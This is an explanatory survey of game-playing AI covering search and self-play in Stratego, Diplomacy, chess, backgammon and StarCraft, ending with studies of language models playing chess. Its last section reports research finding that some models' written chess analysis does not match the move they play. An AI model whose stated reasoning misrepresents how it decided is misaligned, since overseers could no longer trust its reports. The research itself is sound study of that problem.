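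The method needs more computation as the number of things a player might be hiding grows. In Texas hold'em, there are 1,326 possible pairs of private cards, and a network can take a probability for each as input. In Stratego, a board game between two hidden armies, there are more than 10^33 possible arrangements of one player's pieces.

### Stratego without search

Each Stratego player secretly arranges 40 pieces on a 10×10 board and tries to capture the opponent's flag. When a piece moves onto an enemy piece, the players reveal both pieces, and the weaker one usually leaves the board. Good players bluff by moving weak pieces as if they were strong.

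DeepMind's program DeepNash, published in 2022, learned Stratego through self-play and used effectively no search. It won 42 of the 50 games that DeepMind counted on the website Gravon. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), who developed a rival program, argue in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* that few top players still used the site. They also report that DeepNash won 19 games and lost 9 at the 2023 world championship, losing to most of the highest-ranked players it faced.

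### Ataraxos and its restrained search

Sokota and colleagues' own program, Ataraxos, also learns through self-play, but it searches before each move. Besides a network for the policy and values, it has a belief network, which estimates the opponent's hidden pieces from the moves so far. A search has four steps:

1. The belief network generates plausible arrangements of the hidden pieces. If there are 20 legal moves, it generates about 50.
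2. The program tries every legal move with every arrangement, about 1,000 combinations in all. It plays each one out to a depth of 40 plies, using its policy for both sides.
3. It estimates each move's value, q(a), by averaging the network's values at the ends of these lines.
4. It adjusts its policy once, for this decision only, and picks a move at random according to the new probabilities.

Because the policy makes its choices during the playouts without seeing the hidden pieces, it cannot act on information it would not have in a real game. This avoids strategy fusion. The adjustment in the fourth step is

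new probability of a ∝ exp[(q(a) + α log ρ(a) + β log p(a)) / (α + β)]

where p is the trained policy and ρ is a policy that moves a random piece. The formula has the same form as KLENT's training target, described earlier. Ataraxos uses 0.002 for α and 0.02 for β, which mainly keeps the new policy close to the trained one.

Suppose the trained policy gives three moves probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, the search estimates their values at −0.01, +0.01 and 0 on a scale from −1 to +1, and ρ weights them equally. The new probabilities are 38%, 50% and 12%. With β set to zero, the second move would get 99%, even though its estimated value is barely higher than the others'.

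Sokota and colleagues measured how much each part of the search matters:

| Version | Seconds per move | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 0.004 | 2,095 |
| Full search | 1.26 | 2,218 |
| 200 playouts of 10 plies | 0.26 | 2,169 |
| Beliefs that assume the opponent moves at random | 1.07 | 2,148 |
| No pull towards the trained policy (β = 0) | 1.26 | 1,733 |

The full search added 123 points, equivalent to scoring about 67% against the raw network. Without the pull towards the trained policy, searching made the program 362 points weaker than not searching. Sokota and colleagues explain that the search then exploits quirks of its own network, which plays the opponent's side in every line, and that other opponents do not share those quirks. Researchers have used a similar pull in the negotiation game Diplomacy to keep a program's play close to human play.

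In 2025, Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, who has won four world championships and held the top ranking for more than 600 weeks. Ataraxos won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. Niemeijer had three weeks to find a weakness and knew that the program would not adapt to him. Training Ataraxos cost less than $8,000, while Sokota and colleagues estimate that training DeepNash cost $3 million to $4.5 million.

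The match does not show how much the search contributed, because Niemeijer did not play the full game against the raw network. He did play both versions of the program at Barrage, a faster form of Stratego with eight pieces a side. Against him, the raw network won 26 games, lost 21 and drew 3, while the version with search won 31, lost 14 and drew 5. The version with search did better, as expected, but with only 50 games in each series the difference could be chance. The raw network also beat two other world champions by wider margins, so even without search the program was stronger than the best humans at Barrage.

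### Hanabi and dou dizhu

The same method helps when players cooperate. In Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other limited hints so that the team can play its cards in the right order. Sokota and colleagues ran 10,000 games with each number of players and counted how often the team reached the maximum score:

| Players | Perfect games, no search | Perfect games, all players searching |
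|---|---|---|
| 2 | 69.6% | 77.5% |
| 3 | 77.6% | 89.9% |
| 4 | 68.5% | 88.4% |
| 5 | 26.8% | 58.1% |

The share rose with each additional player who searched. These gains are much more certain than the one in Barrage because each percentage has a standard error of at most half a percentage point.

In dou dizhu, a Chinese card game in which two players team up against a third, search helped less. Without search, the network beat PerfectDou, the strongest earlier program, by an average of 0.152 points a deal, and search raised the margin to 0.199.

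A longer search would not make Ataraxos stronger indefinitely. Ataraxos adjusts its policy only once, so more playouts can only make that adjustment more accurate. Sokota and colleagues suggest that a search able to solve subgames without listing every possible hidden arrangement might remove this limit.

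## Search that stays close to human play

Copies of one program can do well together at Hanabi because they all interpret a hint the same way, but a human partner may interpret it differently. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, argue that even unlimited computation would not solve this problem. An equilibrium strategy protects a program from losing on average in two-player poker, but it doesn't guarantee good results with human partners in a cooperative game, because many conventions work equally well and people use only a few of them.

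In driving, for example, traffic flows whether everyone keeps left or everyone keeps right, so a program trained only with copies of itself would have an even chance of learning the wrong side for a given country. Language is a more extreme case, since programs that developed a code through self-play would almost certainly not end up with English.

### Diplomacy

Researchers have also studied this problem in Diplomacy, a board game set in Europe on the eve of the First World War. Seven players, each in charge of a power such as France or Turkey, compete for 34 supply centres, and a player who controls 18 wins. On each turn, the players negotiate privately in pairs, but their promises are not binding. They then reveal their orders simultaneously, telling each army or fleet to hold, move, support another unit or carry an army across water. If two units with equal support try to enter the same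 region, usually neither succeeds, so players need each other's help to advance.

Most games end without an outright winner. Researchers then usually divide the points in proportion to the square of each player's number of centres. A player with 10 centres against four rivals with 6 each would get 100/244 of the points, or 41%. Seven equally good players would each average 14.3%.

In the "no-press" version of Diplomacy, players cannot talk and can signal only through their orders. A program called DORA learned this version entirely from self-play. It was superhuman in a two-player form of the game but played poorly with six players unlike itself.

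### A penalty for leaving human habits

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, proposed a search that looks for good moves without straying far from human ones. It starts from a policy τ, trained by imitation on human games, and an estimate Q(a) of what each move is worth. It then looks for the policy π that maximises

Σ π(a) Q(a) − λ Σ π(a) log[π(a) / τ(a)]

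The first sum is the expected value. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as π departs from τ. The number λ sets the size of the penalty.

At the best policy, moving a little probability from one move to another cannot raise the total. This requires Q(a) − λ log[π(a)/τ(a)] to be the same for every move, which gives

π(a) ∝ τ(a) exp[Q(a) / λ]

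Ataraxos's update, described earlier, reduces to this formula when α is zero, but it stays close to a policy learned from self-play.

Suppose people choose move A 80% of the time and move B 20%, but B is worth slightly more, 0.22 of the points against 0.20. With λ at 0.01, B's advantage multiplies its odds by e^(0.02/0.01), or about 7.4:

| Policy | Move A | Move B |
|---|---|---|
| Human policy | 80% | 20% |
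| Strong penalty (λ = 0.1) | 77% | 23% |
| Weak penalty (λ = 0.01) | 35% | 65% |

If B were better by 0.2 instead of 0.02, it would get 65% even under the strong penalty. The search therefore stays close to human habit when the moves differ little in value and departs from it to avoid a serious mistake.

In Diplomacy, the value of an order depends on what six other players do at the same moment. Jacob and colleagues' program, piKL, deals with this in three steps:

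1. The human policy proposes up to 30 likely sets of orders for each player.
2. The program picks one set for each player, and a value network scores the resulting position.
3. It updates its estimate of each set's value, recalculates every player's policy with the penalty, and repeats the process hundreds of times.

Jacob and colleagues put one searching program in no-press games with six copies of the human policy:

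| Search | Average score |
|---|---|
| λ = 0.1 | 21.1% |
| λ = 0.01 | 44.2% |
| λ = 0.001 | 52.7% |
| λ = 0.00001 | 46.9% |
| No penalty | 46.5% |

With λ at 0.1, the program predicted human orders as accurately as the imitation policy and still beat it. With λ at 0.001, it scored higher and predicted human orders better than the search with no penalty.

The search improved results more than the penalty did. In games among a mixed pool of eight programs, the imitation policy averaged 7.9%, an unpenalised search 31.3% and piKL 32.9%. However, even the unpenalised search considered only orders proposed by the imitation policy, so its play could not depart completely from human play.

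### Diplodocus

The penalty matters more during training, when small departures from human play can build up over many games. Diplodocus, a later program from the same group at Meta, trains much as AlphaZero does, but it uses this search in place of MCTS and keeps the human policy fixed. To allow for differences between people, it repeatedly draws a random λ for every player during each search, so some simulated players follow human habits closely and others mainly pursue points. After the first turn, Diplodocus chooses its own orders with a very weak penalty (λ = 0.0001).

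Bakhtin and colleagues ran a 200-game no-press tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one program and six people, who knew that a program was playing but not which player it was. Four programs played 50 games each. The last column gives scores from separate games against other programs:

| Program | Training | Score against people | Score against programs |
|---|---|---|---|
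| Diplodocus-High | Self-play, stronger penalty | 27% | 28% |
| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play, weaker penalty | 26% | 29% |
| BRBot | Learned to beat the human policy | 23% | 18% |
| DNVI | Self-play, starting from the human policy | Not tested | 15% |
| DORA | Self-play only | 13% | 13% |

Among the 43 participants with at least five games, the two versions of Diplodocus ranked first and third by Elo, and DORA ranked 32nd. The scores against people have standard errors of 3 to 4 percentage points, so the gap between Diplodocus and DORA is clear, but the gap between Diplodocus and BRBot could be due to chance. The scores in the last column are more precise, but five of the eight opposing programs used the same kind of search as Diplodocus, which probably favoured it.

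DNVI's low score suggests that starting from human play is not enough. Without a penalty for departing from human play, DNVI predicted human orders less accurately as self-play continued.

Three expert players reviewed anonymised games by the four programs in the tournament. All three picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest and as the one they would most like to work with, although they disagreed about which version. One called Diplodocus-Low "very weak", while the other two thought it very strong or exceptional. The experts criticised DORA for attacking too many neighbours at once. In one game, DORA played France and attacked Italy, its only ally.

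### Cicero

Meta's next program, Cicero, played the full game, including the negotiations. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, describe a planner connected to a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, which they trained on messages from about 40,000 online games. Each time Cicero sends or receives a message, it plans again:

1. An imitation policy predicts each player's orders from the board and from that player's conversation with Cicero.
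2. A version of piKL adjusts the predictions towards orders that would benefit the player concerned. If England promises to retreat but would gain by attacking, Cicero expects an attack more than the promise alone would suggest.
3. Cicero chooses its own orders by maximising Q(a) + λ log τ(a), with λ at 0.003. In the two-move example, it would play B, because B's extra value of 0.02 exceeds the penalty difference of about 0.004.
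4. The language model writes a message that fits Cicero's planned orders and the orders it wants from the recipient.
5. Filters remove messages that are nonsensical, contradict the plan or would lower Cicero's expected score, for instance by revealing an attack to its victim.

Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league with five-minute negotiation periods. Its 82 human opponents did not know that one of the players was a program. Cicero ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five.

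Cicero averaged 25.8% of the points, 1.8 times an equal share among seven players (14.3%). Bakhtin and colleagues compare its score with its opponents' average of 12.4%, but an equal share is a better baseline because the opponents' average is just the remaining 74.2% divided by six.

### Planning, imitation and talk

The league result does not show how much Cicero's messages helped. Diplodocus had scored about as well without any messages, though it played against different people and in a different version of the game.

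Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tested whether the kind of message Cicero sends affects its results by having it play 180 games against copies of itself. In each game, only three of the seven copies could send messages. Depending on the game, they sent Cicero's normal messages, only content about game actions, or random messages from old games. Copies sending the best kind of message gained only 0.2 more supply centres than those sending random ones (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9), while playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8.

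Copies of Cicero may respond to messages differently from people, so this experiment cannot show how much messages help against human opponents. Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran two dozen games with people, and Cicero won nearly all of them. But the human players could reliably identify it, and it was less persuasive and less deceptive than they were. Its success seems to come mainly from choosing good orders.

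Planning improved Cicero's messages. Experts rated 37% as high quality when the language model received the planned orders, compared with 29% when it received only the board and the conversation. But Cicero plans its dialogue around the current turn's orders and does not model how a message might affect a relationship later in the game.

Imitation made planning useful in games with people. DORA also searched before each move, but it scored slightly below an equal share in the human tournament. Imitation alone was also weak, scoring 7.9% in the mixed pool. The combination worked because the search could find strong orders while the human policy realistically predicted what the other players would do.

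### Predicting chess and Go players

Ordinary MCTS already contains a similar penalty. Its formula adds a bonus for moves the policy favours, and earlier work showed that the resulting visit shares approximately maximise expected value minus a KL penalty. The penalty's strength is roughly c/√N, where c is the constant in the bonus and N is the number of simulations. A larger c keeps the search closer to the policy, and more simulations let it move further away.

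Jacob and colleagues added 50 simulations to three of the original Maia networks and to a Go network trained on professional games. They then measured how often each program's preferred move matched the human's:

| Players predicted | No search | Best setting of c | Weakest penalty tested (c = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated about 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% | 47.4% |
| Chess, rated about 1500 | 52.4% | 52.9% | 50.1% |
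| Chess, rated about 1900 | 53.2% | 54.3% | 52.4% |
| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.5% | 57.1% |

Search improved the prediction of human moves in every comparison when the penalty for departing from human play was strong enough. Maia's developers had found that search made its predictions worse, but they had used a standard engine's settings. KataGo's networks, like AlphaGo Zero's, predicted professionals' moves less accurately than networks trained by imitation. Although some of KataGo's networks were superhuman, they matched only about 35–43% of the moves.

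The gain in chess rose with the players' rating and tended to be larger in slower games. For players rated about 1900, search added 0.8 percentage points in games with three minutes per player, 1.7 with ten minutes, and 2.2 with fifteen minutes plus fifteen seconds a move. The last figure is uncertain because it comes from few games, but we would expect this pattern if strong players calculate more when they have time. A search can reproduce some of that calculation, while an imitation network must predict its result from the position.

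The same search also made the programs much stronger. With c at 2, the best setting for the 1900-rated players and the Go professionals, the programs with search scored about 88% against the network without search in both games, which corresponds to a lead of almost 350 Elo points. Jacob and colleagues did not test these programs against people.

In Diplomacy, by contrast, search predicted human moves as well as the imitation policy did, but not clearly better. Search may also add less when the imitation policy is more accurate. Allie's larger network matched 55.7% of human moves in blitz chess without search and 55.9% with it, and the improvement came at ratings of 2300 and above.

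### Allie's thinking time

Search improved Allie's playing strength much more, since its policy alone was too weak to match strong players. Zhang and colleagues added Monte Carlo tree search, guided by a policy and value function learned entirely from human games, and ran more simulations in harder positions.

Allie learned to predict how many seconds a person would spend on each move, and its predictions correlated at 0.70 with the real times. It runs simulations in proportion to the predicted time, with an average of 50 per position. When it predicts that people will think four times as long as average, it runs 200. This also halves the penalty for departing from its human policy, because the penalty shrinks with the square root of the number of simulations.

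The team tested Allie and Maia in 7,483 blitz games against 2,412 people on Lichess. They grouped opponents into 200-point rating bands and measured the gap between each program's performance and its opponents' average rating. A perfectly matched program would have a gap of zero in every band:

| Program | Average gap | Largest gap | Performance against 1100-rated players | Performance against 2500-rated players |
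|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia (network nearest the player's rating) | 146 | 336 | 1251 | 2138 |
| Allie, no search | 127 | 351 | 1134 | 2136 |
| Allie, 50 simulations every move | 80 | 166 | 1180 | 2318 |
| Allie, adaptive search | 49 | 95 | 1196 | 2528 |

Adaptive search gained 210 points over fixed search against the strongest group. Both used the same average number of simulations per position, so the extra strength came from a better choice of where to search. Both also matched 55.9% of human moves overall. Against players rated around 1100, adaptive search made Allie slightly too strong.

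In a survey after the games, many players liked Allie, but several complained about late-game blunders and about long pauses when only one move was reasonable. The pauses suggest that Allie sometimes uses its predicted thinking time to search positions that do not need it.

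## Games played well with little or no search

The strongest chess, Go and poker programs all search before they move. But in backgammon and several video games, programs have matched or beaten very strong human players with almost no search during play.

### Backgammon

In backgammon, two players race 15 checkers each around a track in opposite directions, with dice rolls deciding how far they move. A player who lands on a lone enemy checker sends it back to the start of the track. A normal win earns one point, and a win before the opponent has taken any checkers off the board earns two.

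In the late 1980s Gerald Tesauro built Neurogammon, which learned by imitation from 400 games in which he had played both sides. It played at a strong intermediate level and won the 1989 Computer Olympiad. His next program, TD-Gammon, learned from self-play. In its basic form, it does a one-ply search, using a network to score the position after every legal move and playing the move that scores best.

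The training method, which Tesauro (1995) describes in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, is called temporal-difference learning. After each move, it changes the network's weights by

α (Y(t+1) − Y(t)) × Σ λ^(t−k) ∇Y(k)

Here Y(t) is the network's estimate for position t, α is a small step size, and ∇Y(k) is the direction of weight change that raises the estimate for position k fastest. The sum covers all the positions so far. Suppose the network estimates a player's chance of winning at 50%, then at 60% one move later. The first estimate was probably too low, so training raises it a little. With λ at 0.7, the position before it counts 70% as much in the correction, and the one before that counts 49% as much. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces the next estimate.

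Over many games, information about who won spreads back to earlier and earlier positions. The network can then give good estimates for positions that would otherwise require searching many moves ahead.

TD-Gammon matched Neurogammon after 200,000 games of self-play, even when its only inputs were the positions of the checkers. Neurogammon also had hand-designed inputs, such as the strength of a blockade. When Tesauro added those inputs to TD-Gammon, it became much stronger than Neurogammon and every other program. Comparing the two programs is not a fair test of imitation, because TD-Gammon learned from hundreds of times as many games. But self-play also let TD-Gammon improve on expert habits. For 30 years, nearly all experts had played certain opening rolls by moving a checker to an exposed but useful point. TD-Gammon's analysis favoured a different move, and by 1995 the old one had almost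 disappeared from tournaments.

### What dice do to search and training

Looking ahead in backgammon takes a lot of computation because of the dice. There are 21 different rolls, with about 20 legal moves for each, so a two-ply search has to consider about 20 moves, each followed by 21 rolls with 20 replies, or 8,400 positions. A third ply raises this to about 3.5 million, compared with 27,000 for three plies in chess with 30 legal moves per position. Pruning also helps less, because a strong reply to one roll doesn't refute a move when the opponent may roll something else. *A Parallel Network that Learns Backgammon* (1989) points out that this makes judging positions more important than lookahead, unlike in chess.

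Dice help in training because they lead a program into varied positions even if it always plays the move it rates highest, whereas AlphaGo Zero needed artificial randomness for this. They also help games between untrained networks come to an end, which gives the network a result to learn from.

Tesauro suggests that dice also make positions easier to evaluate. A small change to a backgammon position usually changes the chance of winning only slightly, while moving one chess piece can turn a win into a loss. TD-Gammon's estimates are often wrong by a tenth of a point or more, and the best moves may differ by only a hundredth. It still ranks the moves well because they lead to similar positions, so the network makes nearly the same error on each.

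### What search added to TD-Gammon

TD-Gammon's results against top players improved with each version. Version 1.0 lost 13 points over 51 games. Version 2.0, which searched two plies, lost 7 points over 38 games, and version 2.1 lost 1 point over 40 games against the former world champion Bill Robertie. These matches do not isolate the effect of search, because version 2.0 also had much more training and luck has a large influence over so few games.

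Tesauro and Galperin (1996), in *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search*, provide a better test. They used 800 positions in which TD-Gammon had already played out every legal move many times to estimate its value. They then measured how much value each program lost by choosing inferior moves. Their rollouts followed each move for a few steps with random dice and scored the final position with the network. The last column multiplies the loss by 25, roughly the number of moves a player makes in a game:

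| Player | Points lost per move | Points lost per game |
|---|---|---|
| TD-Gammon, one ply | 0.0120 | 0.30 |
| TD-Gammon, two plies | 0.0084 | 0.21 |
| Smaller network, one ply | 0.0152 | 0.38 |
| Smaller network, quick rollouts | 0.0043 | 0.11 |
| Smaller network, thorough rollouts | 0.0032 | 0.08 |
| Best humans (estimate) | 0.005–0.006 | 0.13–0.15 |

Searching a second ply cut TD-Gammon's loss by about 30%, and thorough rollouts cut the smaller network's loss by nearly 80%. The quick rollouts took 9 seconds per move on 32 processors of a supercomputer. Rollouts with TD-Gammon's network had an even lower loss, 0.0018, but Tesauro and Galperin distrust this figure because the same network produced the reference values.

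Kit Woolsey, one of the world's top backgammon players, thought TD-Gammon judged complicated positions better than any human but made mistakes in technical ones, where a person could calculate the right play. Tesauro expected a three-ply search to fix many of its endgame errors, and later versions played significantly better with one. According to *Programming backgammon using self-teaching neural nets* (2002), TD-Gammon rivals human experts without lookahead and surpasses the best of them with shallow lookahead. Backgammon therefore needs much less search than chess.

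### StarCraft II

In the video game StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other's buildings. They act at the same time, and each sees only the parts of the map near their own units. DeepMind's program AlphaStar chooses from about 10^26 possible actions at each step and takes thousands of actions in a ten-minute game. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, chose a method that doesn't use search, to avoid errors from an imperfect model of the game.

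AlphaStar first learned by imitation, from 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22% and then from 16,000 wins by players rated above 6,200. The resulting policies had an average rating of 3,699, above 84% of ranked players. This is strong for imitation alone, but about 2,500 points below the cutoff for the second set of games. Allie's search-free policy had a similar weakness.

The team then used self-play, which has a particular difficulty in StarCraft. Strategy A may beat B and B may beat C, while C beats A, so a program that only plays its latest version can go round in circles. AlphaStar therefore trained in a league with three kinds of player:

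- Main agents played against themselves and past members of the league, meeting the opponents they found hardest most often.
- Main exploiters looked for weaknesses in the current main agents.
- League exploiters looked for strategies that nobody in the league could beat.

After 44 days, the main agents' ratings averaged about 6,050, above 99.8% of ranked players. League training had added about 2,350 points, a gap at which the game's rating formula predicts they would win practically every game against the imitation-only version.

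However, about 180 of the roughly 90,000 ranked players rated higher than AlphaStar. It also played under anonymous accounts, so opponents had little chance to study it. Vinyals and colleagues note that their test does not measure how well it would perform against people who played it repeatedly.

Human games remained important throughout the league. In a smaller experiment, with one map and one pairing of armies, the team compared different ways of using them:

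| Use of human games | Elo |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, no self-play | 936 |
| Self-play starting from the imitation policy | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for departing from that policy | 1,400 |
| The same, with strategies sampled from human games | 1,540 |

Without human games, AlphaStar was weaker than the easiest opponent built into StarCraft, which had a rating of 418. Starting from human play improved little on imitation alone unless training also kept the program close to human play, as in Diplomacy. Vinyals and colleagues explain that a program trained to fight with ground units will do worse when it first tries aircraft. It is very unlikely to discover by chance the long sequence of actions needed to build aircraft and use them well.

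### Dota 2 and Generals.io

Other programs have learned without human games. OpenAI Five played Dota 2, a video game between teams of five. Vinyals and colleagues report that it defeated a professional team and 99.4% of online players, but with simplified rules, a limited choice of characters and some hand-written components. It trained against current and past versions of itself, with hand-designed rewards for making progress during a game, according to *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026).

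Straka and colleagues trained their own program without past opponents or such rewards. In Generals.io, two players spread armies across a grid of up to 23×23 squares, most of it hidden, and try to capture each other's base. A turn lasts half a second. The team trained a network of 15 million parameters for seven days on four graphics chips, rewarding it only for winning. An untrained network almost never finds the enemy base, so the team placed the bases 2 to 6 steps apart in the first training games, then increased the distance in stages to 17–28 steps.

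The network chose its moves on a laptop CPU. It led all ten weekly rankings during a two-month trial and beat the two highest-rated humans 189–67 and 32–18. The 32–18 result is less certain because it is only just outside what chance could explain between equal players. The network also won all 13 games against Human.exe, a hand-written program that tries about thirty kinds of plan each turn.

The network seems to have learned some of the reasoning needed to search when information is hidden. After the players first met but before the enemy base was visible, one attention head focused on the correct 3×3 block of squares 32% of the time, compared with 1.6% for a random guess. Straka and colleagues did not test whether the network uses this information to choose its moves.

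### Solly

The evidence from Liar's Poker is weaker. Each player holds hidden digits and bids on how many times a digit occurs across all hands. *Beyond Reasoning* (Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues, 2025) describes Solly, a program trained with the method behind DeepNash, which learned Stratego with effectively no search.

Solly played 100 hands of each of three simplified versions against experienced former Wall Street players. It won 48% and 55% of hands in the two-player versions and 54% against two opponents at once. Its winnings did not differ clearly from zero in any version. Solly may be about as good as these players, but 100 hands are too few to rule out a sizeable difference. In the smallest version, an opponent trained specifically to beat Solly won 56% of 1,000 hands.

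### A network that leaves time for search

Barriga, Stanescu and Buro (2017), in *Combining Strategic Learning and Tactical Search in Real-Time Strategy Games*, compared a network directly with the search it had learned from. They used microRTS, a simple strategy game for research. The search looks ahead to choose among four ready-made strategies, each based on attacking with a different type of unit. The researchers ran the search for 10 seconds on each training position and trained the network to predict its choice.

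During play, each program had 100 milliseconds per decision. The network needed only 3 milliseconds, but on its own it scored 44% against the strategic search. Barriga and colleagues then gave both programs a second search to control units in combat. The strategic search got 20 milliseconds, which left 80 for combat, while the network left 97. The program using the network then scored 57%.

Each comparison used only 60 starting positions, so both results could be chance. Searching during combat had a much clearer benefit, since the network with combat search beat the network alone in every game. The network helped mainly by making a broad decision quickly, which left time to search where details mattered.

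### Why training can replace so much search

Video games leave little time for search, and each decision covers only a small part of the game. AlphaStar waits an average of 0.37 seconds between observations, so looking ten of its own decisions ahead would cover about four seconds of a ten-minute game. There are 10^26 possible actions, so a search could try only a few that a policy suggested. It would also need estimates of what hidden units were doing and what the opponent was choosing at the same moment. Backgammon has no hidden pieces and gives players more time, but deep search still takes a lot of computation because of the dice.

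Self-play moves much of the work of looking ahead into training. A network can learn from these games which choices tend to work out well, then use what it learned to choose in a fraction of a second. Each of AlphaStar's learning systems processed about 50,000 steps a second, or about 190 billion over 44 days. KLENT showed that training without search can also be efficient in board games.

Search might still improve these programs, since neither Vinyals and colleagues nor Straka and colleagues compared their program with a version that searched. When researchers have made such comparisons, search has often helped even a strong policy, as with TD-Gammon's rollouts and Ataraxos in Stratego.

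Playing against humans is also a limited test of a program's strength. The largest ChessBench network's blitz results against people would look like top play if there were no stronger chess engines. AlphaStar and OpenAI Five had no comparable search programs to play against, so their results don't show how much better a program could play.

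## Language models that play games

A large language model first learns by imitation. It trains to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous collection of human writing, which includes records of chess games. Since 2024, developers have also trained "reasoning models", which write out their working before they answer. When such a model plays chess, the written working may serve as a search, or the model may pick its move much as a raw network does, with little influence from the text.

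### From game records to written reasoning

OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct (2023) showed how well a language model could play chess by imitation alone, predicting the next move without writing any analysis. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2026) cites an estimate of around 1,700 for the model's rating. On chessbenchllm's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, a leaderboard for language models, it has a rating of 1,643, still the best result for a model without written reasoning.

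Newer models usually play much worse when they answer without reasoning. In that setting, GPT-5.5 rates 103 and Claude Opus 4.6 rates 7, while a program that moves at random has a fixed rating of 400. Illegal moves probably explain most of these low ratings. In chessbenchllm, a model gets one retry after an illegal move and loses the game if the retry is also illegal. GPT-4, which rates 6, picks a legal move on its first try 87% of the time. If its retries were equally reliable, it would forfeit about half of its games within 40 moves, whereas the random program never forfeits.

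Reasoning models took some time to pass GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct. In August 2025, OpenAI's o3 won an exhibition for language models with an estimated rating of 1,686, according to Chessdom. *ChessArena* (2026) tested 13 models in over 800 games and reports that none beat the Maia network that imitates players rated about 1100. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) uses 100 new positions, so models cannot have memorised the answers. When the benchmark launched in December 2025, the best frontier model scored below 40%, while the best two of five human testers solved 75% of a smaller sample.

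Models released in 2026 play much better. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, tested three of them at a high reasoning setting. Each model played 32 games, four against each of eight engines with Lichess ratings from 1,978 to 2,865. chessbenchllm uses other opponents, including Maia networks and other language models, and a different Lichess scale, the one for slow games. All the models in this table used high reasoning except Gemini 4 Carbon, which used medium:

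| Model | Bhaskar and colleagues | chessbenchllm | Games on chessbenchllm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Not tested | 2,243 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2,201 | 2,178 | 18 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not tested | 1,996 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Not tested | 1,867 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2,071 | 1,587 | 23 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1,822 | 735 | 14 |

The two tests give Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly the same rating, but their ratings differ by almost 500 points for Sol and by more than 1,000 for Luna. A difference between the rating scales would have shifted Gemini's rating too, so the two OpenAI models may be more sensitive to how a test presents the game.

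Neither set of ratings is precise. The Elo formula gives a standard error of roughly 90 points for 32 games against Bhaskar and colleagues' opponents, so the 130-point gap between Gemini and Sol could be chance. chessbenchllm's 95% interval for Gemini 4 Carbon runs from 2,038 to 2,449. The best general-purpose models are clearly stronger than GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, but well below the median grandmaster's Lichess blitz rating of 2,730.

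### Does longer reasoning help?

Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Chess*, compared more than 50 models and found a clear separation between those that reason and those that don't. A more direct test is to run one model at several reasoning settings, since a higher setting lets it write more before it moves. These ratings come from chessbenchllm:

| Model | None or minimal | Low | Medium | High | Extra high |
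|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | – | 188 | 516 | 681 | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 328 | 649 | 1,866 | 1,755 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 103 | 523 | 464 | 378 | 501 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | – | 457 | 307 | 735 | 1,585 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 1,225 | 1,507 | 1,587 | 1,495 |

Each rating is based on 13 to 82 games and has a margin of error of about 110 to 250 points, but some of the gains are far too large to be chance. Gemini 3 Flash gains about 1,200 points between its low and medium settings, and Luna gains 850 at its last step. GPT-5.5 plays better with reasoning than without it, but shows no benefit from reasoning longer. Tree searches usually improve more smoothly as their budget grows.

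Some of the gain comes from avoiding illegal moves. Gemini 3 Flash's first attempt is legal 92% of the time at the minimal setting and 98% at medium. The newest models also do better at higher settings, but the evidence is weaker. GPT-6 Astra is rated 1,864 at medium, based on only 14 games, and 1,996 at high.

### Does the analysis match the move?

If a model's written analysis serves as its search, the model should play the move that the analysis favours. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, checked this with Qwen3-8B, a small open model. They first taught it a fixed format in which it lists candidate moves, gives each a likely continuation and a chance of winning, and names the best. They then trained it further by reinforcement learning, rewarding one version only for the right move and another also for accurate and consistent analysis.

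| Training | Found the right move | Played the move its analysis rated best | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format only | 21% | 96% | 1,160 |
| Rewards for the move | 53% | 72% | 1,670 |
| Rewards for the move and the analysis | 54% | 98% | 1,706 |

Rewarding the model only for its move more than doubled its accuracy, but its analysis got worse. The continuations it wrote agreed with Stockfish's on 18% of moves, down from 32%. Even when a model usually plays the move its analysis rates highest, the analysis may not determine the move, because the model could choose a move first and then write the highest chance of winning beside it.

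Dionisopoulos and colleagues found that the training data affects how well a model's reasoning matches its move. They trained one version of a 7-billion-parameter model on single best moves and another on lines of four to six plies, then used reinforcement learning on both. The two versions performed about equally well in tests, but the one trained on single moves often produced reasoning unrelated to its move. In one example, its reasoning covered a king move and ways to activate its rooks, but it then pushed a pawn on the other side of the board. The reasoning of the version trained on lines mostly matched its moves. Another language model was used to rate this consistency, and its ratings agreed only moderately with those of two human experts.

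In *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, Parfenova (2026) removed the names of moves from explanations and asked a model to guess which move each one supported. GPT-4.1-mini recovered 38–40% of the moves from its own explanations, but two other models recovered less than 10%. GPT-4.1-mini may have done better only because it tends to choose the same moves when given the same position.

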